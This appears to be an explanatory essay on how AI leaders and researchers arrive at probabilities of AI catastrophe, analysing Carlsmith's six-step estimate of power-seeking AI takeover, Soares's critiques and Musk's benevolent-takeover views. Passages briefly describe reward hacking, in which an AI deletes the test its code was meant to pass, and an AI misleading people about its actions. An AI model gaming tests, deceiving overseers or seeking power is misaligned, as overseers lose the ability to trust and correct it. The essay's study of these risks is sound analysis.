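Altman considers losing control a disaster. On the podcast *Figuring Out With Raj Shamani*, he named two ways AI could go badly wrong. In one, people intentionally or accidentally hand the future to systems far more capable than themselves and cannot take it back. In the other, a single person, company or country becomes much too powerful. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* reports the remarks and describes the first scenario as a soft surrender of human choices rather than a robot uprising. Neither scenario requires anyone to die, so when Altman told TMZ that the odds of AI wiping out humanity were very low, he was leaving out both. Ana could likewise call her 4 percent "very low" and still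 worry about the other 16.

Musk expects roughly the outcome Altman fears. He predicted in July 2026 that humans would probably not be in charge in ten years, and he also said that AI will eventually control almost everything, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. He was more explicit in February on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, where he called it foolish to assume that people could keep control of AI with a million times their intelligence. He named Iain Banks's Culture novels as the closest thing to a non-dystopian future. In those books, enormously intelligent machines called Minds run a rich, spacefaring civilization where humans live comfortably without being in charge.

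Musk thinks whether the future is good or bad depends on what the AI values. He told Patel that an AI whose purpose was to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops, because people are more interesting than rocks. Patel objected that the AI might turn people into something it found even more interesting. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would give the AI only a few more identical robots and would destroy all the information it could get from watching people. His reply gives a reason to expect such an AI to keep people alive, but much less reason to expect abundance, since the AI could study people without making them happy. He also conceded that the AI might not stick to its mission.

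The choice of definition matters most for someone with Musk's expectations. Suppose, for illustration, that a person gives humans a 10 percent chance of staying in control and sees an 80 percent chance of a good future whether or not they do. The chance of a good future with humans in control is then 8 percent. Two people who agree on all of this could still report odds of safety that differ by a factor of ten, because one regards losing control as a catastrophe in itself.

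The case for counting a benevolent takeover as safe is that people would be healthy, rich and free to do most of what they liked. Patel told Musk that it seemed very implausible for humans to keep 99 percent of the control. The case against is Altman's point that people could not take control back, so nobody could correct the machines' values if they turned out to be slightly wrong or changed later. Better forecasting would not settle this dispute, because it is about values as much as about AI, but speakers can make clear which view their number is based on.

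### By what date

The odds also depend on the period they cover, because more can go wrong in a century than in a year. A steady risk of 1 percent a year adds up to about 10 percent over ten years, 22 percent over twenty-five and 63 percent over a hundred. Someone who believed this could honestly quote any of the three totals. The danger from superintelligence is unlikely to be so steady. Many people expect it to be greatest around the time the first such systems appear, in which case the total would rise steeply for a few years and then level off.

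Huang's estimate of zero runs only through 2030, which shows how much an estimate can depend on the period it covers. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* presented it as a reply to Coxon's warning about the end of the decade, while Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world* presented it as a reply to Evan Hubinger, who had led alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10 percent "within the next decade", which runs to 2036.

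Huang and Hubinger could both be right. If the risk were spread evenly over Hubinger's ten years, a little more than 4 percentage points of it would fall before the end of 2030, which would conflict with Huang's zero. If Hubinger expected the dangerous systems to appear only in 2032, he could accept Huang's zero without changing his own figure.

Huang has never given a percentage for any period after 2030, but his other remarks don't suggest that he expects trouble in 2031. In July 2026, when he was Nvidia's chief executive, he told Axios that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense", and he attached no date (*Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, 2026). In December 2025 he had told Rogan that an AI takeover was "extremely unlikely", as Ticong (2025) reports in *AI Isn't Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia's CEO Tells Rogan*. The two answers are compatible because a takeover is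 the wider event. It could leave people alive, so it makes sense to give it a slightly higher probability than extinction.

Musk predicted an age of abundance to *The Economist* and said, "Let's see where we stand in 2036," according to the transcript *Elon Musk on AI*. That forecast is better specified than any of his odds because it has a date, although he attached no probability to it beyond calling abundance the most likely outcome. The most likely outcome is whichever has the highest probability on a given list, and it can have a probability below 50 percent. If Ana split her 60 percent for flourishing into four equal versions, each would have 15 percent, and the mixed outcome would become her most likely future.

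### Whether superintelligence arrives

Ana's table gives the odds if superintelligence arrives. If she thinks it has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040, she multiplies her 20 percent risk of catastrophe by one half and gets 10 percent overall.

The remaining 90 percent combines a 40 percent chance that superintelligence arrives and no catastrophe follows with a 50 percent chance that nobody has built it by 2040, so it is easy to misread as confidence in safety. If superintelligence is built by then, Ana's numbers imply a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. A listener who took the 10 percent for the danger of building it would underestimate that danger by half.

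Very different beliefs can also produce the same overall figure. One person might think superintelligence has an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2040 and a 12.5 percent chance of causing catastrophe if it does. Another might put those chances at 20 percent and 50 percent. Both would report a 10 percent overall chance of catastrophe, even though they disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive and how dangerous it would be.

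This is one reason to be cautious when founders seem to have grown more worried. If Ana raised her chance of arrival from 50 to 90 percent, her overall risk would rise from 10 to 18 percent, even though she would think superintelligence no more dangerous than before. Amodei's 25 percent in 2025 may not be an increase, since he had given that figure before and Axios puts his estimates at 10 to 25 percent. Even a real increase could mean that he expected superintelligence to arrive sooner, because he later described such figures as unconditional probabilities, according to NDTV.

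Whether a risk estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives hardly matters for Musk, who expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. If he is 95 percent sure that it will arrive by some date, a 20 percent risk given arrival becomes 19 percent overall. The assumption can matter much more for a skeptic, who can give a risk close to zero because he thinks that nobody will build superintelligence, without believing that it would be safe. Huang has dismissed "god AI" as a myth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth*. He also told Rogan that AI was becoming safer as it became more powerful, which is some evidence that he thinks it would be safe, but an estimate of zero alone would not be.

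Multiplying the chance that superintelligence arrives by the risk if it does leaves out disasters that don't need superintelligence. A terrorist might use a much weaker system to make a biological weapon. If Ana thought there was a 4 percent chance of such a catastrophe by 2040 if superintelligence had not arrived by then, she would add half of that, 2 points, for a total of 12 percent.

Speakers also attach other conditions, often without noticing. When Musk forecast abundance, he assumed there would be no third world war. A nuclear war in 2030 would prevent that abundance, but it would not count against his odds on AI unless AI had caused the war. Amodei now makes his answer depend on the choices of companies and governments.

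### What a well-specified statement would contain

A founder who wanted to specify exactly which event the number covered would name the outcome, its cause, the deadline and the conditions, and give the probability of intermediate outcomes. The founder would also set thresholds for terms such as "catastrophe", which might mean that a tenth of humanity dies, and "loss of control", which might mean that people could no longer shut the systems down or replace them.

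Ana might put it this way: "I think there is a 50 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence by the end of 2040. If they do, within ten years of its arrival I see a 4 percent chance that AI kills everyone, an 8 percent chance that people survive but permanently lose control, and an 8 percent chance that people use AI to cause some other catastrophe. I give 20 percent to a mixed result and 60 percent to one that is clearly good for almost everyone." Her listeners could then calculate that she gives a 2 percent overall chance to extinction from superintelligence built by 2040, and a 10 percent chance to any of the three catastrophes. Those who shared Musk's view of the Culture could count some of the 8 percent for lost control as good and calculate their own total.

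## Numbers reached by overall judgement

Ana worked out her estimate in pieces. Some researchers have also built estimates step by step, but founders rarely show any working. Usually a founder has a general impression and turns it into a round number when an interviewer asks for one. The founder has reasons for hope and fear, compares AI with something familiar, picks a number that feels about right, and often moves it toward numbers other people have already given. These stages can overlap, and nobody can observe them directly in another person. Much of the best evidence comes from Hinton, who isn't a founder but has talked openly about his own figure.

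### Whether the reasons support the number

Musk expects a good outcome mainly because he thinks a truth-seeking AI would find people interesting. In his conversation with Patel, he added that an AI has to exist to understand the universe (xAI's stated mission), so it would want intelligence to survive and spread. He also pointed out that humans could have exterminated chimpanzees but instead set up protected zones for them.

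Patel doubted that truth-seeking leads to kindness. Soviet and Nazi physicists discovered new physics, he said, and nobody would want them to become more powerful. Musk answered that those physicists had to seek the truth to make things work, and that they were stuck in systems they could not escape. This supports Patel's point, because it means a mind can be rigorous about physics while serving a terrible regime. Patel also raised reward hacking, in which an AI in training earns its reward by cheating, for example by deleting the test its code was supposed to pass. Musk replied that nobody can fool physics. A test firing does show whether a rocket engine works, but the AI could still mislead people about what else it had done. To address this, Musk proposes a "debugger" that would let engineers trace a mistake or a deception to its origin, which he considers difficult but possible.

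Even if every step of this argument held, it would not lead to 80 percent. It describes an AI that sticks to its mission, and Musk declined to promise that Grok would. "These things are only probabilities, they're not certainties," he said. The argument also depends on which company's AI matters most. Patel put xAI's revenue at about $1 billion, compared with $10 billion for Anthropic and $20 billion for OpenAI. Someone who accepted all of Musk's reasons could say 95 percent if they expected an AI like Grok to win and keep its values, or 60 percent if they doubted both. The argument also doesn't explain why Musk said 80 percent in 2024 and 90 percent in 2026.

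He also gave Patel a stranger reason. If our world is a simulation, whoever runs it would presumably switch off the boring versions, so the most interesting outcome is the most likely. This is at least an argument about probability, but it doesn't show that the outcome will be safe, because a war against machines would also be interesting.

Musk's number can't be derived from his reasons for fear either. He told Rogan that an AI programmed to think misgendering was the worst possible thing might annihilate all humans to prevent it, according to Musk Wiki. The example shows how a badly chosen goal could end in disaster, but not how likely developers are to choose one. Temperament may explain as much of his 80 percent as his reasons do. Fortune (2024) noted that Musk has described himself as "pathologically optimistic". A forecaster who knows this about himself should lower his first guess,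 and Musk has not said whether he did.

Amodei gave his 25 percent in September 2025 and published a long essay on the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*, four months later. Amodei (2026) warns readers against treating the essay as the reasoning behind such a number: "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood." He worries because AI systems have become predictably better as developers added computing power, AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could be one or two years away, and the world is "considerably closer to real danger" than it was in 2023. He also writes that he believes deeply in humanity's ability to prevail, which is closer to faith than to evidence.

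He also lists ways he could be wrong. AI might advance more slowly than he imagines, the risks might not materialize, or there might be other risks he has not considered. The first two possibilities are reasons to lower an estimate of the danger and the last is a reason to raise it, but he does not say by how much. A reader could agree with all of this and put the danger at 10 percent or 40 percent, so Amodei's 25 percent has to rest on a judgement he made separately. The essay did not need to justify a number, because he wrote it to start on a plan for dealing with the risks.

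Rohin Shah gave clearer reasons for his estimate. In 2019, as a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, he told researchers at AI Impacts that AI had about a 90 percent chance of being safe, even without extra work from people like himself. Asya Bergal, one of those researchers, published a summary of the conversation. Shah expected AI to develop fairly gradually, so that researchers would notice safety problems and correct them. He also thought that more powerful systems would become easier to interpret, because they would rely on features of the world that humans use too. Unlike the claim that people are more interesting than rocks, both expectations can be checked against later events.

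Shah's figure covered only the danger that an AI comes into conflict with people because its goals differ from theirs. It left out, for example, a future in which AI helps only some groups of people and their values win. When readers questioned the figure, he told them not to take it too seriously. He said he might have given 80 or 95 percent at another time of day or with slightly different wording, but probably not 70 or 99. So even with explicit reasons, he could settle on a number only to within about 15 points.

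Shah's number was far from the philosopher William MacAskill's, but after they talked it over, Shah thought they agreed on most things except how to combine the considerations. He expected to agree with MacAskill more than with a randomly chosen safety researcher who also said 90 percent. Two people can share their reasons and give different numbers, or give the same number for different reasons, because the reasons don't determine how much weight each one gets. Shah later joined Google DeepMind. His estimate is older than ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what he would say today.

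### Familiar comparisons

People who lack a way to weigh their reasons often turn to a comparison. ZME Science quotes Hinton saying on BBC Radio 4 that he knows of almost no case in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one, except a baby and its mother, along with his estimate of 10 to 20 percent. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reports that he also compared humanity to the owner of a tiger cub, who ought to worry unless he can be sure that it won't turn on him.

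These images suggest that there is something to fear, but not how much. The same image can also be used to reassure people. Musk has used chimpanzees to argue both that humans won't be in charge and that they will be left alive.

A reference class is a more disciplined comparison, because someone has to count the cases. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that starting from such counts is much more likely to produce a realistic estimate than reasoning about the case at hand. Zach Freitas-Groff applied this method to superhuman AI in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a paper on the website of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The table gives four of his classes, with figures for a fifty-year period.

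| Reference class | What he estimated | Weighted average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species driven extinct | 6.7% | 0–67% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 3.9% | 0.6–6.3% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | Almost 0–58.5% |
| Other alleged threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | 0–0.06% |

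The average for species is more than a thousand times the average for asteroids and similar threats. The estimate therefore depends mostly on which class AI is placed in, and there is a case for each. AI resembles a new species in being more capable than the creatures already here, but it also resembles an asteroid in being one of many things that people have said could end humanity, none of which has. The estimate also depends on how the average is calculated. The species figure is an ordinary weighted average, and it drops to 0.5 percent with a geometric average, which gives less influence to a few very large values.

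Inventions, such as nuclear weapons, look like the most natural reference class. No invention has caused human extinction, so the observed frequency is zero, but that doesn't mean the next invention is perfectly safe. Freitas-Groff therefore starts the count with half an extinction and half a survival, a standard Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. If there have been ten threatening inventions, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5 divided by 11, or about 4.5 percent. Starting with one whole extinction and one whole survival would instead give 1 divided by 12, or about 8 percent, and the historical record can't be used to determine which starting count is right.

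Humanity could also have survived all ten inventions even if the risk was high. If each had carried a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, humanity would have had about an 11 percent chance of surviving them all. People can make this count only in a world where humanity survived.

Freitas-Groff combined his reference classes in several ways and got a chance of extinction by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He estimated that AI might come to control 5 to 60 percent of humanity's resources. He calls the exercise rough and says it required many subjective judgements. Critics call this sort of argument "reference-class tennis" because each side offers its own class and both end up relying on their intuitions. He accepts part of the criticism, but replies that some classes are more plausible than others and that the exercise shows which ones a person must accept to reach a high or low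 figure. For instance, a high figure for extinction relies on the comparison with what humans have done to other animals.

Musk's 20 percent for annihilation is above the top of that range for extinction. He could still be right, but past cases alone would not support his figure. He would need to explain why AI is more dangerous than those cases suggest.

### Choosing a round number

Hinton's public estimate of the risk from AI narrowed over about two years. In March 2023 a CBS interviewer asked him for the chance of AI wiping out humanity. He laughed and put it "somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent", adding only that it was "not inconceivable", according to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* (2023), a post that restores the context of the phrase. By 2025 he was saying that the chance of AI taking over was very likely more than 1 percent and less than 99, and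 that nearly all experts could agree on that. He then narrowed it to 10 to 20 percent, which Fortune reports he called a "wild guess". His argument, including the examples of the mother and baby and the tiger cub, supports a chance between 1 and 99 percent but doesn't explain why he chose 10 to 20.

A round number is in one way more honest than a figure like 17 percent, which would suggest that the founder had measured something. Rounding can reduce accuracy when forecasters have good evidence. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Jeffrey Friedman, Joshua Baker, Barbara Mellers and colleagues, 2018) reports that rounding a large set of geopolitical forecasts made them less accurate. A founder's odds on superintelligence are a guess, so rounding them probably loses little information.

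"Fifty-fifty" can be a probability, but it is also an everyday way of saying "I don't know". Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that people who answer 50 percent often mean that they have no idea and are not giving a probability. None of the founders' figures in the table is 50 percent, but Christiano's is, for the case in which developers press ahead as fast as they can. The number alone doesn't show whether he weighed the two sides and found them equal or is very unsure.

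Hinton told *The Guardian* in October 2026 that his number wasn't a prediction and that he only wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, according to a Chinese account of the interview, DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%*. He said nobody would get into a car that had a 10 percent chance of overturning. Speaking to reporters in Austria, he placed himself between deniers who say zero and prophets of doom who say 99 percent. He said his number also means that people will probably be fine if they do the right thing, according to News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*.

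A number used this way means roughly "unlikely, but far too likely to ignore", and 10, 15 or 20 percent would do equally well. DoNews notes that Hinton's figure has risen from 10 percent in 2023 to 10 to 20 percent. If he picked both figures to convey seriousness, the change is not evidence that AI became more dangerous.

The same estimate can also sound very different depending on whether a speaker gives the chance of a good outcome or a bad one. In November 2026 Hinton put humanity's chance of survival at 80 to 90 percent, according to Heute's *Nobelpreisträger schockt*. Musk has given almost the same odds of an "awesome" future. Survival is a lower bar than an awesome future, so Hinton may well be the more worried of the two, but their reputations differ much more than their percentages do.

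### Figures already in circulation

A number that people have just seen affects their next estimate, which psychologists call anchoring. In a classic experiment that Amos Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median guess was 25 percent among those who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65, although everyone knew the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

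Other people's estimates of AI risk are relevant evidence, and Hinton has deliberately adjusted his own in response to them. In 2024 he said that his own view was that the existential threat was more than 50 percent likely, but that he did not say so because other people thought it was less. He arrived at 10 to 20 percent after taking account of the opinions of everybody he knew. The following year he said that he was in the "unfortunate position" of agreeing with Musk on that range.

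Giving weight to other informed people is sensible, and averages of several independent guesses usually beat a typical single guess, but these guesses aren't independent. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent already allows for his colleagues' views, so someone who averages it with their figures counts them twice and never learns of his own estimate of 50 percent. After Bergal's summary called Shah's optimism unusual, one reader worried that people would conclude that high-status experts thought catastrophe very likely and adopt the same view. Researchers call such a chain of borrowed beliefs an information cascade.

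In September 2026 the same figure came up in several interviews within weeks. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. On September 9 the BBC's Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton whether he believed the chance was greater than 10 percent, and he called 10 percent not unreasonable. Shontell then asked Altman whether there was a 10 percent chance of extinction. He refused to give an estimate, but his "10 or eight or six" was close to her number. Huang attacked Hinton's figure of 10 percent or more on *The Ezra Klein Show*. If Hubinger had written "more than 5 percent", the interviewers would probably have asked about 5, and Hinton might have found that reasonable too.

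*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, sharply criticizes people in Silicon Valley for trading their p(doom) numbers "a bit like baseball cards". It also says that even 5 percent should be cause for extreme alarm, so it objects more to how casually people use the numbers than to the numbers themselves.

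### Whether to give a number at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote the 2024 essay with the asteroid example, argue that without a close reference class or a tested theory, an estimate of the probability of extinction from AI is only the forecaster's judgement. They say that stating it as a percentage makes it look more rigorous than it is. Freitas-Groff's results mostly support them on reference classes, since a method that can give 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 6 is of very little use to a policymaker.

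Huang made the complaint more bluntly on Klein's show. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said of Hinton's figure, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). He is right, but his own figure of 0 percent is no more scientific. Hinton replied on CNN that Huang's confidence was misplaced because nobody can accurately calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed before.

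Hinton had admitted as much about his own figure on the BBC. He told Derbyshire that people had never created beings that might soon be smarter than themselves and that "nobody knows how to estimate it", but 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports that when she repeated the figure, he said yes. His answer is consistent, because a person with no method for finding the right number can still reject some of the wrong ones. Hinton did so when he said it would be "very foolish" to assume that the risk was as low as 1 percent, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. His reason, that nothing like this has happened before, is a better argument for doubting 1 percent than for choosing 10 percent.

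The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people who refuse to state a number still act on one, and that stating it at least lets other people dispute it. Suppose a government would accept a 1 percent risk of catastrophe for the benefits of superintelligence, but not a 5 percent risk. If it lets companies go ahead, it is acting as though the risk is below 5 percent, even if no official has given an estimate.

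Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments can choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. This works for modest measures such as outside testing of new models, which is worth having whether the risk is 0.1 percent or 20 percent, but not for drastic ones. Whether to halt the training of more powerful systems depends heavily on how large the danger is, and a government that declines to estimate it must still either halt the training or allow it. Some judgement about the size of the risk is therefore unavoidable, but a single figure isn't necessarily the best way to express it. Shah's "80 or 95, but not 70 or 99" is a better model, because listeners can see how far the number might have moved on another day.

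## Numbers built from steps

Someone who doesn't trust a single overall judgement can split the route to disaster into steps, put a probability on each and multiply them. Forecasters call this decomposition. Ana did it with two steps when she multiplied the chance that superintelligence arrives by the risk if it does. Each step still requires a guess, but a listener can see which guess to dispute.

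### The chain rule

The multiplication follows the chain rule of probability. The chance that several things all happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second if the first has happened, times the chance of the third if both have, and so on. For three events:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The upright bar means "given". The rule is a theorem, so mistakes come from the numbers people put into it, often because they forget that the later probabilities are conditional. Suppose a traveller needs three trains to run on time, and each does so on 70 percent of winter days. Multiplying 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 gives 34 percent. But if the first train is on time, the lines are probably free of snow, so the traveller might give the second train 90 percent and, if that is also on time, the third 95 percent. The chance that all three are on time is then about 60 percent.

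### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate of this kind. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated the probability that by 2070 AI systems outside human control will permanently take power from nearly all of humanity, with disastrous results for its long-term future.

His argument concerns systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. He gave a 65 percent chance that such systems would be possible and affordable to build by 2070. If they are, he thought there was an 80 percent chance of strong incentives to build them. He left the other 20 percent for the possibility that collections of specialized programs would do the same jobs without strategic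 planning.

He found the next step harder to judge. He gave a 40 percent chance that systems that never seek power against their designers' wishes will be much harder to build than systems that do seek it but look good enough to release. Training a system to behave well in every possible situation looked very hard to him, but he thought it might not be very hard to train one to behave well in the situations it will actually meet.

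If safe systems are that much harder to build, he gave a 65 percent chance that some released systems would seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage in total, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He didn't go higher because he expected smaller accidents to come first, and because companies have strong reasons to prevent large ones. If that happened, he gave a 40 percent chance that the power-seeking would grow until nearly all humans had permanently lost power. If it did, he gave a 95 percent chance that the loss would be an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces what humanity could become.

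The running product of the steps falls from 65 percent to 52, 21, 14, 5.4 and finally 5.1, which Carlsmith reported as about 5 percent. He would have added a point or two for routes that skip a step, for example if researchers built a dangerous system out of curiosity when nobody had a strong incentive to. He left out catastrophes in which people use AI against one another, so his figure covers less than Amodei's 25 percent probably does.

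Modest changes to the probabilities of the steps change the total a lot. Raising the alignment step (whether safe systems are much harder to build) from 40 to 50 percent raises the total by a quarter, to 6.4 percent. Adding ten points to each of the first five steps raises it to 12 percent, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.8 percent. Few people could say whether their probability for a step is 40 or 50 percent, so the method is precise only to within about a sevenfold range. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses for the steps gave totals from about 1 to about 40 percent, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

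### Why Carlsmith raised his estimate

By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his estimate from 5 percent to more than 10 percent. He explains why in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had put 65 percent on the dangerous kind of system becoming feasible, and 5 divided by 65 is about 8 percent. His original estimate therefore implied that if such machines came into existence, he would feel about 92 percent sure that humanity would be fine. He realized that he wouldn't feel that way when facing a machine better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. He had made the estimate without imagining the machine as real.

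He also describes a limit on how far a consistent person can expect to change their mind. Someone who gives 5 percent today can think it at most 50 percent likely that they will ever give 10, because half of 10 percent is already 5. If a person can predict that they will be more frightened next year, some of that fear belongs in this year's number. (The rule works in both directions, so someone who is 99 percent sure of doom should think it very unlikely that they will ever become hopeful.)

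In late 2025 Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. He wrote at the time that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. He had spent much of the year working out the most promising plan for making superintelligence safe, which made him more pessimistic. He thought the plan was either to get lucky or to have AI systems weaker than superintelligence solve the problem, quickly and under commercial pressure, in a field where nobody can learn from the worst failures by trial and error.

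### Cautious guesses make small numbers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence since 2001, calls the error he sees in estimates like Carlsmith's the multiple-stage fallacy. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, applied this criticism to the report in detail in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). He points out that people who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to choose numbers near the middle. If they give every step a probability of about one half, an argument with n steps gets a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever it is about. Six steps give 1 in 64, or about 1.6 percent, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5 percent. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it came mostly from how Carlsmith had divided the question.

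Soares's example of the fallacy is a forecast by Nate Silver, the American election analyst. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, assumed an even chance at each, and so gave him about a 2 percent chance of winning. Trump's victory alone doesn't prove that 2 percent was too low, but the method was faulty. A candidate who survives the first few stages has proved stronger than he looked, so his chances at the later ones should rise well above half.

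Carlsmith replied that some predictions really do require many things to happen, such as a prediction that someone will be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark next New Year's Day, shortly after winning the lottery. He thought the case for catastrophe naturally divides into at least three parts: dangerous AI has to arrive, safety has to be hard, and people have to fail at it. His report includes a version with three steps at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which also gives about 5 percent. That counts somewhat against Soares's suspicion, though Carlsmith admitted that he was used to thinking in six steps by then.

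Soares gave the same three steps probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 77 percent. He also filled in the six-step version, as did a group of superforecasters recruited by the forecasting company Good Judgment. Carlsmith (2023), *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reports the superforecasters' answers. Each percentage in the table assumes that the rows above it have come true.

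| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous kind of AI feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| Strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| Nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
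| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 69% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about every step up to and including alignment, where their running total is 42 percent, twice his 21. They were less worried about what happens next, above all about whether a disaster costing a trillion dollars would grow into humanity losing power. Someone who heard only their overall figures would think they were less worried about AI at every step. Their 40 percent on the last step is mostly a judgement about values. If they had used Carlsmith's 95 percent there, their product would be 0.5 percent.

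The product of the superforecasters' median answers is also much smaller than the 1 percent they gave when asked about the whole argument directly. Multiplying medians could explain some of that gap, because the middle answer to each question can come from a different person. But the fallacy would also produce such a gap. Even Soares, who was trying to avoid the fallacy, got 69 percent from six steps and 77 percent from three, and he thought both were too low.

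*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error. Suppose someone lists ten ways AI could cause a catastrophe and gives each a 10 percent chance. If the ten are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. But if good safety research would prevent all ten and bad research none of them, the true total might be close to 10 percent. The estimate can therefore depend on whether a person lists the conditions a catastrophe needs, which makes it look less likely, or the forms it could take, which makes it look more likely.

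### When safety needs several things to go right

Carlsmith tried to remove some of the bias by restating his argument in positive terms, estimating the probability that each step would not happen. He got about a 95 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares objected that this is the same calculation turned around. In both versions, catastrophe is avoided if any one of the six steps doesn't happen.

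Soares offered a version in which safety, rather than disaster, has to meet a list of conditions. In it, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and work on it competently. A cautious person might give these 50, 75 and 60 percent, which leaves a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Soares said these weren't his own numbers. He wanted to show that the same careful, middling style of estimate that gives Carlsmith a 5 percent chance of disaster can give someone else 77.5 percent.

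Carlsmith answered that survival doesn't require all three conditions. People might survive with less than twenty years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If humanity had a 40 percent chance of surviving when at least one condition fails (an invented figure), its overall chance would rise from 22.5 percent to 53.5 percent (22.5 plus 40 percent of the remaining 77.5).

Which of the two lists someone uses depends on what they expect to happen if nobody does anything special. Someone who thinks AI will be safe unless several safeguards fail in a row will naturally list the failures and get a small risk. Someone who thinks it will be deadly unless people accomplish several difficult things will list the accomplishments and get a large one. The arithmetic fits either view, so people can start to settle the question only by arguing about how AI systems work.

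### Failure as the default

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and knowledge anything like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They expect AI systems that don't hate people but pursue strange preferences until humanity is extinct. They reach this conclusion by separating easy predictions from hard ones, not by multiplying the odds of separate steps. They compare their prediction to saying that an ice cube will melt in hot water: nobody can say where each molecule will go, but almost every path ends with melted ice. They decline to predict when superintelligence will arrive or how it would kill people, and are confident only about the outcome.

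Their view is conditional on someone building superintelligence soon, so it isn't a prediction that humanity will die. They write that "the situation is not hopeless" because governments could still stop anyone from building it. They point out that many people in the 1950s expected a nuclear war that has not happened.

The ice cube is a good comparison only if nearly all the ways of building a superintelligence lead to the same outcome. The usual argument is that values like ours are a tiny fraction of all possible values, so an AI's values will probably be different. Soares adds that an AI indifferent to people could destroy them in many crude ways, while people would need to use AI for the far more delicate task of stopping every other dangerous system and securing a good future. He also expects few useful warnings, because he thinks there is only a narrow range of capability in which an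 AI could do enormous damage but not destroy humanity. Even a warning might not help, in his view, since governments didn't ban risky experiments on viruses after COVID-19.

Carlsmith disagreed about the warnings. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control, he would expect research bans, and perhaps countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centers. Much smaller accidents, such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, changed how the world treated nuclear power. Soares agreed that such a catastrophe might change minds, but thought one was unlikely to fall in the narrow range.

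Scott Alexander makes the case for gradual correction in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026). He starts from the least capable AI that could work out how to give AI systems the right goals. It might be no smarter than the best human researchers, since a company could run millions of copies to do centuries of work. If that AI arrives before any AI that could defeat humanity, it can do the research that people could not finish in time. He also thinks the tiny-fraction argument proves less than it seems to, because developers do not choose an AI's values at random. Language models already know a great deal about human values, and training a model to behave well in some respects seems to improve much of the rest of its behavior.

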